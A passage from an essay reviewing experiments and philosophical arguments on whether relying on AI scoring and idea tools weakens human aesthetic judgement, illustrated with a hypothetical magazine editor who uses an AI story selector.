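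Liu and colleagues also ran a small test of how well students judged their own ideas. After listing uses, each student picked their most creative idea, and the researchers measured how far its rating fell below that of the student's best-rated idea. On day 7 the average shortfall in novelty was 1.03 for the ChatGPT group and 0.97 for the others, a difference well within chance. So five days of use had no detectable effect on this kind of judgement. However, the test compares each choice with two raters' scores, so it mostly measures shared taste. A student with unusual preferences would do badly on it even if their judgement had not declined.

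A larger experiment found a lasting effect from seeing strategies for generating ideas, but not from seeing ready-made ideas. In *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024) asked 460 people to list creative uses for three objects. Some saw seven ideas from GPT-4o, some saw seven strategies based on a standard brainstorming checklist, and some saw nothing. After playing a game for a minute, everyone listed uses for a new object without help. People who had seen strategies now produced less original ideas than people who had never had help, and their ideas were more alike as a group. People who had seen ready-made ideas were about as original as those who had never had help, and Kumar and colleagues report that their ideas were not lastingly more alike.

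This seems to conflict with the student study, in which people worked with ChatGPT directly. But six minutes with a list is much less exposure than five days with a chatbot. Kumar's participants also seem to have largely ignored the list, since their ideas were no more alike than other people's even while it was on the screen.

The effect of the strategies is more interesting for editors because it suggests that people may keep a procedure after they have forgotten the examples. An editor might forget which stories a selector recommended, but if it explained every score under the same five headings, she might still read new stories with those headings in mind.

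### Learning to judge as the machine does

The clearest evidence that people can take on a machine's judgements comes from a task with right answers. In Vicente and Matute (2023), *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people looked at images of invented tissue samples and decided whether each contained more dark cells or more light ones. Some had advice from a simulated AI, which was good except that it was always wrong about samples with 40% dark cells. In an experiment with 199 people, the group with the AI misjudged 35% of these samples, while the group without it misjudged 6%. When the first group then worked without the AI, they still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% in the other group.

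The researchers then added samples split exactly in half, which the AI had never advised on. People who had worked with the AI put 58% of them in the category it had wrongly favoured, compared with 43% for people who had not. These samples had no right answer, which makes sorting them a little like choosing between two equally good stories, and the AI's bias carried over to them.

Knowing that the AI made mistakes was not enough to protect people from its influence. In a further experiment with 197 people, 81% noticed errors in the AI's advice, but the error rate on the 40% samples fell only from 37% to 33% when the AI was switched off. However, these people had learned the task only minutes earlier, and the researchers tested them immediately after switching off the AI. An editor with 20 years' experience has far more judgement of her own when she starts using an AI selector, and may recover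 it more easily when she stops.

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, measured how people's judgements changed as they interacted with an AI. People saw 12 faces for half a second, said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy, and then saw the AI's answer. Half of the sets were actually sadder, but the AI called about 65% of all sets sad. People called 49.9% of the sets sad before they had seen any of the AI's answers, and 61.4% by the last block of trials. They gave each answer before seeing the AI's, so the rise came from their own judgement becoming more like the AI's rather than from copying.

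The same research also found that, in a task with moving dots, an accurate algorithm made people's own estimates more accurate. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates just as much in the wrong direction, but people thought it had influenced them less. Accuracy and bias are harder to identify in matters of taste, so an editor who drifts toward an AI selector's choices may have no way to find out whether it is improving her taste or distorting it.

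Just seeing AI-generated images can change what people expect. Glickman and Sharot showed some people Stable Diffusion images of financial managers, 85% of which depicted white men. Afterwards these people more often chose a white man when asked which of six faces was most likely to belong to a financial manager, while people who had seen abstract patterns did not. These experiments don't show whether weeks of looking at AI illustrations also changes which illustrations people like.

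People's standards can also rise without any change in what they prefer. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. They included only models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Among 14 pairs of models that came up often in both years, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Individual voters also became harsher. But the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner stayed flat in 2024.

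Chen and colleagues attribute the harsher votes to progress across the field, which raised people's expectations of any chatbot. Similarly, an editor who rejects more stories after five years of using an AI selector may just have become stricter. To detect a change in her taste, researchers should look at how she ranks stories rather than how many she accepts. The stable result on Chatbot Arena is also an average, so it could hide voters whose preferences moved in opposite directions. Those voters were judging chatbot answers, most of which people want to be useful rather than beautiful.

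### Lost confidence and lost skill

There is less evidence that people who rely on AI lose the ability to choose without it. In Horwath (2026), *Now Entering*, an essay on AI in office work, a 28-year-old copywriter who now manages a group of AI agents says, "I don't know if I could do my job the old way." He had worked like this for about a year, but his team had also shrunk and his work had broadened, so he might have been unable to do the job the old way even if he had lost no skill.

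In a second experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 640 people solved puzzles that gave three words, such as "shelf", "log" and "worm", and asked for a fourth that joins with all of them ("book"). People who had practised with hints from an AI later solved a smaller share of the puzzles alone than people who had practised without help, by about 11 percentage points. The experiment took ten minutes, so the gap may show that people were still adjusting to working without the AI, not that they had lost an ability.

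Studies of experts outside the arts are a natural place to look for more, but they support only an analogy. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made an estimate, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final estimate. The researchers measured the weight that each expert gave to the advice:

$$w = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{AI's advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

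A pathologist who starts at 40%, sees advice of 60% and settles on 50% has moved half of the way to the advice, so $w$ is 0.5. The pathologists' average was 0.51, and the advice seemed to influence them more under time stress. An editor with a deadline might respond similarly. But this result only shows anchoring while the advice is on the screen, not how well the pathologists would work without it.

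Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, argue that research has focused too much on what AI adds and too little on what people may lose through disuse. They compare AI with satellite navigation and propose ways to test for a similar loss in creative work. But an editor is less likely than a driver to notice the loss, because a driver who can no longer find the way will end up in the wrong town, while an editor whose judgement has weakened will still fill the issue, perhaps with good stories.

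### Seeing the gain but not the loss

In *Individual Gain, Collective Loss*, Mikeda (2026) uses metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, to suggest why people might not notice such a change. In Mikeda's account, regular use of AI gives people plenty of practice at predicting how the model will respond and at steering and polishing its output, but much less at setting their own goals, exploring alternatives, judging originality and reflecting on the work afterwards.

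A writer can easily see that a paragraph has become clearer. She can tell whether it has become more ordinary only by asking whether other people with the same tool would have written much the same thing, and nothing on the screen prompts her to ask. The writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were in this position. Mikeda also cites the finding by Anderson and colleagues that people took less responsibility for ideas they had with ChatGPT (48%, against 64% in the comparison group). People who feel that an idea is only partly theirs may have less reason to learn from it.

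This is a plausible account of why people fail to correct convergence, but it doesn't yet explain a loss of taste. A novelist working alone in 1990 couldn't see what thousands of other novelists were writing either, but this did less harm because her ideas didn't come from the same source as theirs. A writer's source of ideas can therefore change while her ability to judge originality stays the same. For taste to erode, that ability must also weaken through lack of practice, and Mikeda states clearly that the paper proposes this mechanism but doesn't test it.

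Mikeda suggests that AI tools could show users how their work compares with what the model typically produces. This comparison could also test whether an editor's taste has changed. Suppose an editor likes a story about a lighthouse keeper, but drops it after seeing that the model has written hundreds of such stories. Her taste was sound, but she lacked information about the other stories. If she sees the others and still can't tell whether hers is different, her taste itself may have changed, which would be more serious.

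Editors are also better able than the writers in Mikeda's account to see when work is becoming alike. An editor who reads 200 submissions an issue will notice when 40 of them have the same ending, but she can't tell from reading them that four other magazines have the same shortlist.

### Judging for oneself

Even if a test found that the editor's taste was intact, some philosophers' arguments imply that she could still have lost something during the five years she followed the scores. Their case rests on three premises, and each faces a serious objection when applied to editing.

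The oldest is the acquaintance principle, which the British philosopher Richard Wollheim named in *Art and Its Objects*. It holds that judgements of aesthetic value must rest on one's own experience of the object, and that people can pass them on only within narrow limits. You can learn from a friend that a film lasts three hours, but if the friend tells you it is beautiful, you have a reason to see it and can't yet properly call it beautiful yourself. On this view, an editor who rejects a story because a selector gave it 3 out of 10 hasn't judged the story.

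Philosophers dispute the principle, partly because people seem able to judge some conceptual art from a description. A more practical objection is that editors have always relied on other people. Junior readers sort the submissions, agents recommend manuscripts, and test audiences tell film editors where a joke fails. Editors also learn what to look for from mentors and critics. Even without such teaching, people are influenced by other people's taste. *Social Factors in Aesthetics*, for instance, reports that pressure to conform affects aesthetic judgements, and cites similar effects on music preferences and opinions about clothes.

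The objection shows that depending on others is normal, and that the principle can't forbid shortlists. An editor can decide not to read a story without claiming that it is bad. But a selector affects taste differently from a mentor. A good mentor sends the apprentice back to the page to see why a scene drags, so she still makes the judgement herself, but she can't tell from a score alone what to look for.

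An AI may also influence an editor more strongly than a human mentor does. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people changed their answer 33% of the time when an AI disagreed with them and 11% of the time when another person did. Their own judgements also drifted toward the AI's but not toward other people's. This was partly because people gave more weight to answers labelled as an AI's, and partly because the AI's answers were more biased than other people's. A mentor with strong, constant opinions might therefore have as much influence, but five editors usually have different mentors, whereas they may all use the same AI.

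### Whether the looking is part of the point

The second premise is that working out a judgement has value of its own. In *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen observes that people want their aesthetic judgements to be correct, which suggests that they should defer to experts, yet they also expect one another to reach those judgements through their own efforts. Nguyen resolves this apparent conflict by comparing appreciation to a game. Someone doing a crossword tries to get the right answers for the sake of solving it, so looking them up would defeat the purpose. *Art as a Shelter from Science* (2023) adds that expert opinions about art have some use, but people avoid relying on them because they have adopted a social rule that protects the activity of appreciation.

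If this is right, the editor who followed scores for five years missed much of what makes reading fiction worthwhile, whatever she published. There is some evidence that writers lose something similar. Mei, Brewis and colleagues (2025) found in *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* that AI improved people's performance in creative writing but diminished their experience of it.

Other philosophers object that Nguyen undervalues getting the judgement right, an objection that is especially strong for professionals. Unlike a crossword solver who spends an hour on a wrong answer, an editor who enjoys reading a pile of manuscripts but picks the wrong one lets down an author and several thousand readers. Readers still experience whatever she publishes for themselves, so a selector need not deprive them of that experience.

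A shortlist could even give the editor more of the experience that Nguyen values. Reading 200 submissions at 15 minutes each takes 50 hours. If a selector cuts them to 20, she can read every remaining story three times in 15 hours. *The Variance Paradox* (Ghafouri, 2025) makes a related theoretical argument that AI first narrows variety but can later help people find new combinations, provided they actively select and rework what it offers.

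Whether she can use the time this way depends largely on her employer, who may prefer to give her a second magazine. Closer reading can also recover only so much. Martínez Marín's *Varieties of Aesthetic Autonomy* distinguishes several kinds of autonomy that apply at different stages of appreciation. An editor can judge 20 stories entirely for herself after letting a machine decide which 20 deserve her attention. This is close to anlen and Cizek's worry about who gets the first look at documentary footage. An editor who reads only what the machine selects also gets less practice at recognising a good story in an unpromising pile.

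### When the score becomes the goal

The third premise is that simple measures can replace richer values. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a couple on a long European holiday who wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners because they hadn't reached the daily target on their fitness trackers. They had probably never decided that steps mattered more than music or friends. Value capture happens when people with rich or still developing values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually as a number, and start basing their decisions on the simplified version instead.

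An editor might care about stories that are funny, honest or strange in a way she can't quite describe. Her AI selector gives each story a score out of 10. At first she uses the scores to decide what to read first. Then she cites them when the publisher questions a choice, because "it scored 8.6" is easier to defend than "it stayed with me". After a few years she may feel uneasy about printing anything below 7. If the tool disappeared, she might still look for the stories it would have scored highly, which is the second outcome in the table. People who use fitness trackers can come to pursue a number for its own sake, but nobody has shown that editors who use AI scores do the same.

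Editors have also long worked with sales figures, audience ratings and the records of comparable titles, and not all of them have lost their taste. Nguyen argues that people aren't captured by an outside measure if they use it as a rough guide, and monitor and adjust it in light of their own richer values. An editor who reads stories in order of score but forgets the score once she starts reading would be using it this way.

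It is hard to know whether she really forgets it, because people in the dot experiment misjudged how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. How often she overrules the selector doesn't show this either, since she might agree with it simply because its choices match her taste. To test this, an assistant could, with her consent, add two points to the displayed scores of some stories picked at random. If she accepted 10% of the stories with true scores and 16% of those with raised scores, the higher scores alone would account for six extra acceptances per hundred stories with raised scores.
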